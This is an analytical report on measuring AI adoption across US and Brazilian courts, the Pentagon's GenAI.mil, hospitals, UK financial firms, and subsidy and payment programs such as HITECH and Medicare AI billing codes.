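State courts handle most US cases, but the evidence on their AI use is weaker. Thomson Reuters Institute, the research arm of a company that sells legal software, produced *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025) with the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that supports state courts. LawNext (2025), a legal technology news site, reports that 443 judges and court staff responded in March and April 2025, and 17% said their court was using generative AI. That is a share of respondents, several of whom could work in the same courthouse, and a clerk may not know whether a judge uses AI. The figure is also probably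 out of date. The next edition, *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), published in August 2026, describes state courts as moving past the question of whether to adopt AI and into the harder work of adopting it.

Brazil appears to have gone further. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, surveyed them about their AI projects and published the results in its *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). Of the 51 courts that answered, 33 (64.7%) had AI in production, five were developing it and three were testing it. A single court in this survey can run every courthouse in a state, and one tool in use anywhere in the state is enough for it to count as having AI in production. IT staff filled in 78.4% of the forms, and they may know which tools are installed without knowing who uses them.

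The 65% figure for Brazil is the share of courts that use AI, while two other figures cover projects and people. CNJ's *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) found that 92 of the AI projects it counted (58.6%) were finished and in regular use. In a 2024 CNJ survey, about half of the judges and staff who answered had some experience with generative AI, according to Justen (2026).

### The Pentagon counts users

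GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform for general-purpose AI, opened in December 2025. It gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models such as Google's Gemini, largely for office work. The platform passed one million unique users within two months, according to *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, published by the department under its other name, the War Department. In June 2026 the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, put the number at 1.5 million, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The department gives more than 1.6 million for the first six months.

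In September, James Mazol, a senior research official, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel (57%) "have used" GenAI.mil. He estimated that about half a million of them, or about 17% of all personnel, use generative AI "pretty much every day" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited a top department official for a weekly count higher than the total. A platform can't have more users in a week than it has ever had, so at least one of the two numbers is out of date or counts something else, such as sessions or accounts.

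The starting point is also uncertain. Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025. Mazol gave a similar figure, roughly 80,000, but for the start of the second Trump administration in January 2025. Growth since then is very large on either date, but much faster if Michael's date is right.

None of these officials published their counting method. It isn't clear whether the 3 million includes contractors, who can use the platform. If it doesn't, the 57% is too high. The counts also reveal little about classified work, since Mazol said the newest commercial models had yet to move to the secret and top secret networks. The figures do show that the department authorized a tool and deployed it to its whole workforce, and that at least a large minority had opened it within ten months.

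### The rest of the economy

The available baselines for these numbers differ. A survey of UK businesses found that the share using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for only about an hour and a half a week on average.

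Hospitals, at 77%, and financial firms, at 86%, look like the fastest adopters when compared with the UK figure, but only slightly ahead of the norm when compared with the 70%. Neither comparison fits their reputation as conservative institutions, and their size probably explains much of this.

Most UK businesses have fewer than ten employees, so any survey that counts each business once will tend to put them behind hospitals and banks, even if every department is equally likely to use AI. For example, if each department had a 10% chance of using AI, independently of the others, a small business with one department would have a 10% chance of counting as an adopter, while a hospital with 20 departments would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20). The real effect is smaller because departments copy one another and share a software budget.

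### Four figures that cannot be ranked

It is tempting to line up the headline numbers and conclude that banks lead, hospitals follow, judges come third and soldiers last.

| Setting | Headline share | Unit | Tools that count | Least that earns a "yes" | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial firms | 86% | Firms | Any AI | Use somewhere in the firm | Published October 2026 |
| US hospitals | 77% | Hospitals | Generative AI | Use somewhere in the hospital | April to October 2025 |
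| US federal judges | 61.6% | People | Mainly twelve named tools | Rare use at work | December 2025 |
| US defense personnel | 57% | People | One platform | Having used it once | September 2026 |

The two highest figures count organizations and the two lowest count people, so the size effect would produce this ordering even if AI had spread equally far in all four sectors. The figures also cover different tools. A bank counts as an adopter if it uses a predictive fraud model, but the hospital figure excludes predictive AI. With predictive AI included, the hospital share is 81%. The Pentagon's figure leaves out a soldier who uses ChatGPT on a private phone but has never opened GenAI.mil, while the judges' figure would include a judge who did the equivalent.

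The dates of these figures matter more than they would for older software. Generative AI in hospitals' EHRs nearly doubled in one year, so the nine months between the judges' survey and the Pentagon's count could account for more than the five-point difference in their results.

Frequent use by individuals offers the closest to a fair comparison. Among judges, 22.4% use AI weekly or more often, while about 17% of defense personnel use it nearly every day. These frequencies don't match, and the defense figure is an estimate Mazol gave at a conference. Neither the hospital survey nor the regulators' survey gives a figure for individual staff. A hospital at 77% might have a smaller share of clinicians using AI every week than the share of federal judges who do.

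### Who answers

People who use AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, and the effect can be large. Let p be the true share of users, s the share among respondents, and k the number of times more likely a user is to respond than a non-user. Then

s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and solving for the true share gives

p = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

If users and non-users respond equally often, k is 1 and the survey is right. The table shows what happens if users are twice as likely as non-users to respond (k = 2) or half as likely (k = 0.5). The factor of two is an illustration, since nobody has measured k for these surveys. The calculation also ignores weighting.

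| Survey result | Reported share | True share if users respond twice as readily | True share if users respond half as readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial firms using AI | 86% | 75% | 92% |
| US hospitals using generative AI | 77% | 63% | 87% |
| Federal judges who have used AI | 61.6% | 45% | 76% |
| Federal judges using AI weekly or daily | 22.4% | 13% | 37% |

For judges, this range is wider than the nine-point margin of error, and the direction of the bias is unknown. Jaitley and colleagues note that judges who like AI may have replied out of interest, while others who use it may have stayed quiet to avoid revealing it. Four of the 112 responses were emails from judges who skipped the questionnaire and said they don't use AI, so at least some non-users wanted to be counted.

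The hospital survey is less exposed to this error because more than half of hospitals answered, and its weights correct for differences in size, ownership and region. The weights can't correct for enthusiasm, so a small rural hospital with an eager IT director gets the same weight as a similar hospital without one.

An extreme case is the National Center for State Courts' survey of federal and state judges it had identified as early adopters. All of them used generative AI at work, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. The survey was useful for learning what judges do with the tools, but its 100% figure is not a national estimate. A survey in which early adopters are merely overrepresented has a milder form of the same bias, which can't be detected from its results alone. Sending the questionnaire to more judges would shrink the margin of error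 but not the bias. Phoning a few dozen of the 390 judges who didn't reply would help more.

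## Comparisons of adopters and non-adopters: the effect of existing systems

The American Hospital Association's survey records which EHR each hospital runs and whether it uses AI, so researchers can compare the EHRs of hospitals that adopted AI with those of hospitals that didn't. This comparison is useful for studying integration because a hospital has usually chosen its EHR years before an AI tool arrives. Three companies supplied the EHRs of 88% of hospitals in 2024, and Epic alone supplied just over half.

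### How a regression compares hospitals

Epic's customers may differ from other hospitals in ways that also affect AI use. Suppose there are 100 large hospitals, 80 of them on Epic, and 100 small ones, 30 of them on Epic. Among the large hospitals, 90% of Epic customers and 70% of the others use AI. Among the small ones, the shares are 60% and 40%. In each size group, AI use is 20 points higher among Epic customers. But if we ignore size, 90 of the 110 Epic hospitals use AI (82%) and 42 of the 90 others do (47%), a gap of 35 points. The gap is 15 points wider because large hospitals are more likely both to use AI and to have Epic.

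A regression makes this kind of comparison for many traits at once. Sorting hospitals into groups by size, ownership, location and finances would soon leave only one or two in each group, so researchers fit an equation to all of them. When the outcome is yes or no, they usually choose logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

Here p is the probability that a hospital uses AI. Each x is a trait, such as 1 for Epic and 0 for any other vendor, and each b is the change in the left-hand side when its x rises by 1 and the other traits stay the same. The b's are hard to interpret because the same b changes p by different amounts depending on where p starts. A b of 1 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%.

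Researchers therefore convert each b into a marginal effect. They use the equation to predict each hospital's chance of using AI, first as if the hospital had Epic and then as if it didn't, and average the differences. A marginal effect of 20 percentage points could mean a rise from 60% to 80%, a relative increase of a third.

The adjustment also matters in real data. Everson and colleagues looked at which hospitals in the 2024 survey used generative AI in their EHR or planned to within a year.

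| Comparison | Share using or planning | Raw gap | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Oracle | 75.9% v. 38.4% | 37.5 points | 21.9 points |
| Machine-learning models already in the EHR v. no predictive AI | 73.5% v. 15.0% | 58.5 points | 26.2 points |
| In a hospital system v. independent | 67.7% v. 31.3% | 36.4 points | 2.1 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Large v. small | 75.2% v. 45.6% | 29.6 points | −1.5 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

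The gap for system membership almost vanishes after adjustment, partly because Everson and colleagues controlled for each hospital's experience with predictive AI, which hospitals in systems are more likely to have. If joining a system leads a hospital to install predictive models, and those lead to generative AI, the regression attributes that effect to the models rather than the system. The adjusted gap of 2.1 points compares hospitals with the same AI experience and the same vendor, so it does not measure the full effect of belonging to a system.

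### Vendor, system and earlier AI

Richwine and colleagues' regressions on the 2025 survey included system membership, ownership, location, payment arrangements and the poverty of the surrounding area, but not earlier AI experience. System membership was one of the two strongest predictors.

| Trait | Effect on using predictive AI | Effect on using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Epic v. all other vendors | +21.0 points | +20.2 points |
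| In a hospital system v. independent | +24.4 | +16.3 |
| Large v. small | +13.8 | +8.6 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +12.9 | +10.6 |
| Critical access hospital (small, mostly rural) | −8.2 | −3.1 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Most of the effects look smaller for generative AI, but Richwine and colleagues found that the differences between the two columns were generally not statistically significant.

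Overall, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 53% ran Epic. An effect of 20.2 percentage points implies that roughly 86% would have used generative AI if every hospital had Epic, and 66% if none had. Hospitals with Epic are therefore clearly more likely to adopt generative AI, but hospitals can adopt it without Epic.

It's unlikely that hospitals adopted Epic in order to get generative AI, since replacing an EHR is a far bigger project than adding a tool that drafts notes. The more serious worry is that the equation leaves out a trait, such as a capable IT department, that makes a hospital more likely both to have chosen Epic and to adopt AI. Such a trait would inflate Epic's estimated effect by roughly the trait's own effect on adoption multiplied by how much more common it is among Epic hospitals than among otherwise similar ones. If a capable IT department raised adoption by 30 points,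 it would have to be 67 points more common among Epic hospitals to explain the whole 20-point gap, which seems implausibly large. A difference of 30 points is easier to believe and would account for 9 of the 20 points. The finance controls are also crude. They record only whether a hospital is in the top fifth for operating margin, so a hospital that breaks even is treated the same as one close to bankruptcy.

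The effect of earlier AI use is harder to interpret than the effect of the vendor. Integration could explain the 26.2-point effect of having machine-learning models in the EHR (95% confidence interval 16.8 to 35.6), because the connections, approvals and staff that a hospital needed for its sepsis score also help with its next tool. But hospitals that bought predictive models early may simply be more interested in AI. Everson and colleagues also counted generative AI only if it was inside the EHR, which favors the integration explanation. The 2025 result for Epic is more convincing on this point because it also covers tools outside the EHR.

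Hospitals that get AI from their EHR company also use AI for more purposes. Richwine and colleagues asked about 16 uses, and hospitals that reported at least one had 9.4 on average. Among AI users, those with tools from their EHR company had 2.48 more uses than those without. The difference was 1.72 for tools that hospitals developed themselves and 1.24 for third-party tools. Some of this is close to automatic, since each new source of tools is likely to add a few uses. The larger difference for EHR company tools also comes mostly from predictive AI. For generative uses alone, the difference was 1.16 for EHR company tools and 0.93 for third-party tools, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

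### What a hospital saves by using an existing supplier

The most likely explanation for these results is that a hospital has already done much of the work of adoption when it buys from a supplier it knows:

1. Contract. The hospital can add a tool to an agreement it already has. A new supplier means a new negotiation over price, liability and patient privacy.
2. Security review. The security office has already examined the EHR company, but must start from the beginning with a startup.
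3. Data access. A tool inside the EHR can read the medication list and put a draft note in the right field. An outside company needs a connection that someone has to build, test and repair when the software changes.
4. Log-in. Clinicians open the tool from a screen they already use, with the same password.
5. Training. Staff learn a new button instead of a new program.

Existing contracts and security reviews shorten the path to authorized use, a working data connection speeds deployment, and a familiar screen makes routine use more likely. Nobody appears to have timed these steps separately in hospitals, but the explanation can be tested another way. If it is right, the EHR company should dominate where a tool depends on the patient's record and have little advantage elsewhere.

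The 2025 survey mostly fits this pattern. Among hospitals that used AI to write patient portal messages, 77% got it only from their EHR company, as did 67% of those that used it to write discharge summaries. Both tasks begin and end in the EHR. Chatbots for patients can work without the EHR, and 83% of hospitals that had one got it only from other sources. Hospitals usually keep medical images in a separate archive, and 73% of those that used AI to help interpret them also got it only from other sources.

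Existing systems may also explain why federal judges prefer the AI in their legal databases to general chatbots, since their chambers already subscribe to those databases. The evidence for the military comes from case histories, including one of a well-funded tool that was not integrated.

### The evidence against a simple story

Among hospitals that used generative AI, 85% had tools from third parties and 61% had tools from their EHR company, so at least 46% had both. Epic hospitals in this group were 42 percentage points more likely than others to have tools from their EHR company, but there was no difference in their use of third-party tools. Epic's customers seem to have used its AI alongside outside products instead of choosing between them.

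A third-party tool can still be integrated with the EHR, and the survey asked about developer and integration in separate questions. Since 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 61% used some that was integrated, about 16% relied entirely on tools outside the record, or about one in five of the hospitals using generative AI. The 85% figure therefore shows that the EHR company doesn't have to make the tool, but it is weak evidence on whether the tool needs a connection to the record.

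Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, studied ambient documentation tools using data from Showroom, Epic's marketplace for other companies' applications. Showroom listed 12 ambient products in June 2025, and Epic let them see which health systems had installed or were installing at least one. They matched those systems to 2,784 hospitals that ran Epic and found that 1,744 (62.6%) belonged to an adopting system. Three products, DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor, made up more than 80% of the installations.

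Every hospital in this study ran Epic, so differences in vendor can't explain why some adopted AI and others didn't. Yang and Graetz adjusted for hospital traits and still found large gaps.

| Trait | Lower-adopting group | Higher-adopting group |
|---|---|---|
| Workload per employee | Lowest quarter: 61.7% | Highest quarter: 73.1% |
| Operating margin | Lowest quarter: 58.0% | Highest quarter: 67.6% |
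| Location | Outside metropolitan areas: 54.3% | Metropolitan: 64.7% |
| Ownership | For-profit: 28.8%; government: 45.0% | Nonprofit: 70.2% |

Workload was defined as a hospital's yearly outpatient visits plus its inpatient days, divided by its number of full-time staff. The total number of visits or inpatient days made no significant difference to adoption after adjustment. The amount of work per employee did matter, as we would expect if hospitals buy these tools to relieve staff of paperwork.

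The gap between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals is 41 points, about twice the Epic effect in the 2025 survey. It may reflect timing more than a lasting difference. In 2024, 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI in their EHR, but 51.4% planned to within a year. A for-profit chain can decide for many hospitals at once, so the share of for-profit hospitals using it could jump when one or two chains adopt it.

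Adoption here means something between a pilot and deployment. The study counted a hospital system as an adopter even if it was still installing a tool, and counted all of the system's hospitals as adopters even if only one was using it. As a result, 62.6% probably overstates the share of hospitals where clinicians could open the software. On the other hand, the study missed any ambient tool that wasn't in Epic's marketplace. Because hospitals in the same system share decisions, Yang and Graetz did not treat ten hospitals in one system as ten independent pieces of evidence.

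Money and staff also help to explain the effect of system membership. Among hospitals that used generative AI in 2025, those in systems were 23 percentage points more likely than independent ones to have developed some of it themselves and 10 points more likely to use third-party tools. Richwine and colleagues think self-development mostly means adapting commercial models. Hospitals with the highest operating margins were also more likely to use third-party or self-developed tools, but 7 points less likely to use generative AI from their EHR company. Richer hospitals can pay to connect the products they prefer. Hospitals without that money may depend largely on what their EHR company offers.

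### How integration spread a weak sepsis model

An EHR company can distribute a weak tool as easily as a good one. In 2018, Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes using data already in the record, so staff don't have to open a separate program or enter extra data.

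Outside researchers then tested the model. A common measure of such models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results for the original model that range from 0.47 to 0.83. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A clinician who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the alert can come too late to help.

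In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four large health systems. All four had used the original model for live alerts before they switched. To compare the versions fairly, the team set each version's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

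| Result across the four systems | Original model | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copies another's settings may get far too many or far too few alerts. On Epic's advice, the study also excluded some of the hardest patients, those who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the system.

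By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 for live predictions. More than 100 organizations were still using the original, three years after its replacement came out. Wong and colleagues don't explain why. Tuning and checking the new version takes staff time, while the old one keeps running if nobody does anything. Integration may therefore delay a tool's replacement as well as speed its adoption.

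Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, about a third said they had not carried out any of three kinds of local evaluation (testing for accuracy, testing for bias and monitoring after deployment) on most of their models. Everson and colleagues also found that, among hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three kinds of evaluation were 12 percentage points less likely to be current users than those that did just one. So some of the fast adoption that surveys record may reflect a lack of caution.

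### Banks and their suppliers

UK financial firms are getting a growing share of their AI from outside suppliers. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that third parties supplied 17% of AI uses in 2022 and a third in 2024. In their 2026 survey the figure was 39% of reported systems, according to DIGIT. The share rose faster among systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning the most important to their business, from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026.

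These shares count systems, not users, and don't show whether the suppliers were already working with the bank. A fraud model from the company that runs the bank's payments would support the integration explanation and one from a startup would not, but both count as third-party. The cloud figures are more suggestive, because the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported.

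Banks face the same difficulty as hospitals in checking what they buy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article on the same UK survey, reports that only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. Information security and operational resilience were a major constraint on third-party AI for 40% of respondents, and 34% cited a lack of transparency about how outside systems work.

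An international survey gives some evidence that old systems slow banks' adoption of AI. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 203 were fintechs (younger companies that deliver financial services mainly through software) and 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Firms rated their own progress, and 47% of fintechs reported that they had moved beyond pilots to scaling AI or transforming the business with it, compared with 30% of traditional institutions. The Centre suggests that complex older systems and stricter integration and security requirements hold the traditional firms back.

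The gap between fintechs and traditional institutions depends on the kind of AI, and old systems seem to matter most when the AI has to work with them. For generative AI, 75% of traditional institutions had at least reached the pilot stage, compared with 69% of fintechs. Most firms don't build these models themselves, and 63% of all respondents ran internal workflows on models from outside companies. An employee can use such a model to summarize a document without connecting it to the bank's ledger. For AI agents, which often need access to other software to carry out a task, fintechs led 57% to 45%. Hospitals show a similar pattern, with small rural hospitals clearly behind in predictive AI but not in generative AI.

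This evidence is weaker than the hospital regressions. The Cambridge figures are raw gaps, like the 35 points in the invented example, so they don't adjust for differences between fintechs and banks in size, age and location. Participation was voluntary, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented.

The same survey asked 146 companies that sell AI to financial firms how long it takes to get from procurement to full integration. A third said three months or less, and two thirds said six months or less. About one in nine said more than a year, mostly vendors that serve insurers or build specialized tools for highly regulated sectors. These are sellers' estimates of their own speed, and they probably leave out the time a bank spends deciding whether to buy. They probably also leave out sales that fell through, perhaps because a bank's old systems ruled the product out.

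## Natural experiments with money: subsidies and budget lines

Richer hospitals adopt AI more often, but that doesn't by itself show that money speeds adoption. They also tend to have bigger IT departments, and some may be richer because earlier software saved them money. A subsidy law avoids this problem if its eligibility rule has little to do with how much each hospital wants the software, because the eligible and ineligible groups then both include keen and reluctant hospitals.

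In February 2009, Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered US hospitals up to $27 billion to adopt electronic health records and put them to "meaningful use", a standard the health department defined. Hospitals that still fell short after 2015 faced lower Medicare payments.

### Eligible and ineligible hospitals

Congress limited the money for adopting electronic health records (EHRs) to short-term acute care hospitals, excluding psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha used the excluded hospitals as the comparison group in a 2017 difference-in-differences study in *Health Affairs*. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the size of each group and its average yearly gain in the share of hospitals with at least a basic EHR.

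| Hospitals | Yearly gain, 2008–2010 | Yearly gain, 2011–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,268 eligible | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| 851 ineligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Adoption also sped up at the ineligible hospitals, by 3.2 points a year, perhaps because the software improved. Subtracting that from the eligible hospitals' 11.0 leaves 7.8 points a year as the effect of the law. The published estimate is 7.9, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation (2017), and the difference is due to rounding.

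The assumption that both groups' yearly gains would have risen equally without HITECH is doubtful, because eligible hospitals were already starting to climb the S-curve while ineligible ones were still on its flat early part. An effect of 7.9 points a year for five years adds up to about 40 points. In ASTP's series, 84% of acute care hospitals had a basic EHR in 2015, so the estimate implies that about 44% would have had one without the law. As a rough check, extending the logistic growth rate of 2008 to 2010 (r = 0.29) forward from 2010 also gives 44%.

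The close match is partly luck, because better and cheaper software might have raised r without any subsidy. An r of 0.4 would have raised hospital adoption to 58% by 2015, and the effect of the law would then be 26 points instead of 40.

Part of the "before" period also falls after Congress passed the law. Hospitals that started buying in 2009 or 2010 would bias the estimate downward, and hospitals that waited for the final rules would bias it upward. The estimate also combines the effects of subsidies, requirements and threatened penalties, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the subsidies.

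Adler-Milstein told Health Data Management, another trade publication, that the law had an especially strong effect on for-profit hospitals, which she thought had lacked a financial reason to invest. She regretted that Congress had left out some hospitals, which remained far behind.

### Larger and smaller payments

Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*, studied 854 independent hospitals. All of them could benefit from HITECH, so they compared hospitals that could expect large payments with hospitals that could expect small ones.

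Medicare's payment formula made this natural experiment possible. A hospital's first payment was a base amount multiplied by Medicare's share of its inpatient days. The base was $2 million for the smallest hospitals and rose by $200 for each discharge above about 1,150 a year, up to a cap. A hospital with 7,000 discharges had a base of $3.17 million, so it could expect about $1.74 million if Medicare covered 55% of its inpatient days and about $2.22 million if Medicare covered 70%. That difference comes from the patients' ages and has little to do with the managers' interest in software. Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, made additional payments under a similar formula.

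Dranove and colleagues divided each hospital's expected first-year payment by its operating costs, which gave an average of 4.7% and a range of 0.2% to 21%. They then estimated how the payment changed the chance that a hospital without an advanced system would adopt one in a given year. As in the cost study, an advanced system meant electronic order entry or physicians' notes, and they counted adoption from the date of the contract.

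From 2006 to 2008, hospitals that would later be offered larger payments were less likely to adopt, so simply comparing adoption with subsidy size would underestimate the effect of the money. This relationship was stable over those three years, then shifted in favor of the hospitals with larger payments from 2009, which is the pattern a causal effect would produce. The estimates for single years are imprecise, but the pooled estimates show that a payment worth 1% of operating costs raised the yearly chance of adoption by about 12%. The full subsidy raised it by about 70% (95% confidence interval 22% to 127%), from 9.6% to roughly 16%.

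The share of these hospitals with an advanced system rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Dranove and colleagues estimate that without HITECH it would have reached 67% in 2011 and 77% in 2013, so the subsidies brought adoption forward by about two years.

Those two years were expensive because the government also paid hospitals that would have adopted anyway. Of every 100 independent hospitals, 77 had adopted by 2011, but only 10 of them did so because of the law. The average payment was $6.2 million, so the government spent $48 million (7.7 payments) for each extra adopter. Installing and running a system cost an average-sized hospital at least $10 million.

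### Why the estimates differ

| | Adler-Milstein and Jha | Dranove and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Ten functions, each working in at least one unit | Contract for at least one of two advanced functions |
| Comparison | Hospitals that Congress left out | Hospitals due smaller payments |
| Years | 2008–2015 | 2006–2011 |
| Share at the start | About 9% | 48% |
| Effect | 7.9 points a year, about 40 in five years | 10 points by 2011 |
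| Adoption brought forward by | Between three and six and a half years | Two years |

The three to six and a half years are our own extrapolation of the extra time eligible hospitals would have needed to reach 84% if r had been 0.4 or 0.29.

The two studies measure different outcomes, which explains much of the gap between their results. About half of independent hospitals had already signed for one advanced function by 2008, so the law could bring forward adoption only among the rest. Getting all ten functions to work took much more effort, and few hospitals had done it. The studies also cover different years. The first payments went out in 2011, the last year in Dranove and colleagues' data and the first year of Adler-Milstein and Jha's "after" period. Dranove and colleagues therefore mostly measure how hospitals responded to a promise of money, while Adler-Milstein and Jha measure how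 they responded once the money was flowing.

The cost per extra adopter also depends on these choices. The government had paid acute care hospitals about $21 billion by 2017. If 40% of the 4,268 eligible hospitals adopted because of the law, the cost was roughly $12 million for each of about 1,700 extra adopters, a quarter of the $48 million figure. The average payment per adopter is about $6 million in both calculations, so the gap comes from different estimates of how many hospitals would have adopted anyway.

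Both studies found that hospitals were already adopting before the subsidy and that the subsidy sped them up. In one, adoption among eligible hospitals rose 14.2 percentage points a year, compared with an estimated 6.3 without the subsidy. In the other, the full subsidy multiplied the yearly chance of adoption by about 1.7. A forecaster could reasonably assume that a large, dedicated payment roughly doubles the pace of adoption of expensive software. Neither study shows that hospitals used the software well. Dranove and colleagues doubted that two extra years of use did much good, since hospitals were still working out how to cut costs or improve care with it.

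### Billing codes and add-on payments for AI

Medicare has no equivalent of HITECH for AI, but it pays for some AI tools each time a hospital or doctor uses one. The American Medical Association creates billing codes for medical services, and a tool with its own code can appear on a claim. Some codes are permanent. Others are temporary and let Medicare track a new service without promising to pay for it, as *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* explains.

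Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum per stay that depends mainly on the diagnosis, so a hospital that uses a new tool normally bears the cost. A "new technology add-on payment" covers part of it for a few years. *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* gives the example of Viz LVO, a program that checks brain scans for signs of stroke and could add up to $1,040 to the payment for a stroke patient. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, Medicare approved a much smaller add-on of up to $137.53 per case for a tool that flags urgent findings on CT scans, according to *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*, from the American College of Radiology (ACR). Medicare usually caps the add-on at 65% of a technology's cost, which implies a cost of about $212 per case.

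This route is about to get harder. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, had let some devices qualify without evidence that they substantially improve care. McDermott+'s *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule* reports that CMS has repealed this pathway, and according to ACR, the change takes effect with applications for fiscal 2028.

Three analyses of claims count how often doctors and hospitals billed for AI.

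| Claims with an AI billing code | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare, all claims | 4,135 | 157,956 |
| Medicare, submitted by radiologists | 1,507 | 53,586 |
| Medicare, submitted by radiologists and paid | 424 | 17,014 |
| Sample of commercially insured adults | 335 | 6,939 |

The first row comes from Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, the radiologists' figures from Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*, and the last row from *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026).

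Use grew very fast from a tiny base. About 105,000 Medicare patients received a service with an AI code in 2023, or roughly one in 630 people on Medicare. A single Mayo Clinic clinical trial may account for some of the 2023 jump. In the commercial data, about one adult in 1,900 had received such a service over the six years.

One product, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, accounted for 91% of the radiologists' paid claims and 75% of the commercial ones. It was the first AI software that Medicare paid for, in 2018, and the next group of billing codes arrived more than two years later. This fits the idea that a budget line drives adoption, but products tend to get a code first because they are already further along, so part of the head start may have nothing to do with payment.

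Having a code often didn't lead to payment. Medicare paid 47% of the radiologists' AI claims between 2018 and 2023, totaling $8 million, and denied claims worth another $16.4 million. Subtracting 2018 and 2023 from the totals gives a payment rate of about 78% for 2019 to 2022, compared with only 32% in 2023, when claims surged. The researchers couldn't identify the reasons for the denials. The temporary codes are a plausible cause, because Medicare's regional contractors set their own prices for them, and all but one of the codes that Manatt studied were temporary in 2023.

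In July 2026 CMS proposed a more consistent system for outpatient care that would put clinical AI in a category called "Software as a Medical Service." According to ACR's summary, CMS would pay for this software separately and hold current payment categories steady instead of resetting them from claims data. CMS issued the final outpatient rule in early November. Muoio (2026), in *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reports that CMS softened some of its disputed proposals, so the final terms for software may differ from those proposed in July.

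### How the Pentagon gets its money

The US Defense Department plans its spending years ahead and asks Congress for the money each year. If an Army office decides in December 2026 that it needs a new AI tool, the fiscal 2028 budget is already nearly finished, so the office aims for fiscal 2029. It argues its case inside the Army until about the summer of 2027, senior Pentagon officials review the Army's plan that fall, and the president sends the budget to Congress in early 2028. The money can arrive in October 2028 at the earliest, 22 months after the decision. An office that decides just before the summer deadline waits about 15 months, and one that just misses it waits about 27.

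Congress also restricts what defense money can be used for. Research money generally lasts two years, procurement money three, and operations money one, and officials may not use one kind for another's purpose. People in defense call this the "color of money". The system suits a truck, which engineers design, factories build and mechanics then maintain. Software developers do all three at once, so a program manager may have to work out which account should pay for an update. Since fiscal 2021, Congress has let a small set of software programs use a single account for all three kinds of work.

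When Congress misses its October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at about the previous year's level. Under one, the Defense Department generally can't start new programs or increase production rates. From fiscal 2010 to fiscal 2026, Congress passed the defense appropriation on time only once, for fiscal 2019. A new AI program can therefore have full support inside the Pentagon and still wait months to start, while existing programs continue.

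Programs of record matter so much to military vendors because their funding is steadier than a pilot's. A pilot depends on money that someone has found in another account and must find again the next year. A program of record has a place in the Defense Department's five-year spending plan, though Congress still has to approve the money each year. Project Maven, an AI program that analyzes surveillance data, ran for years before officials decided to make it a program of record. A budget line doesn't guarantee delivery, however, as shown by the troubles of OCX, the GPS control software.

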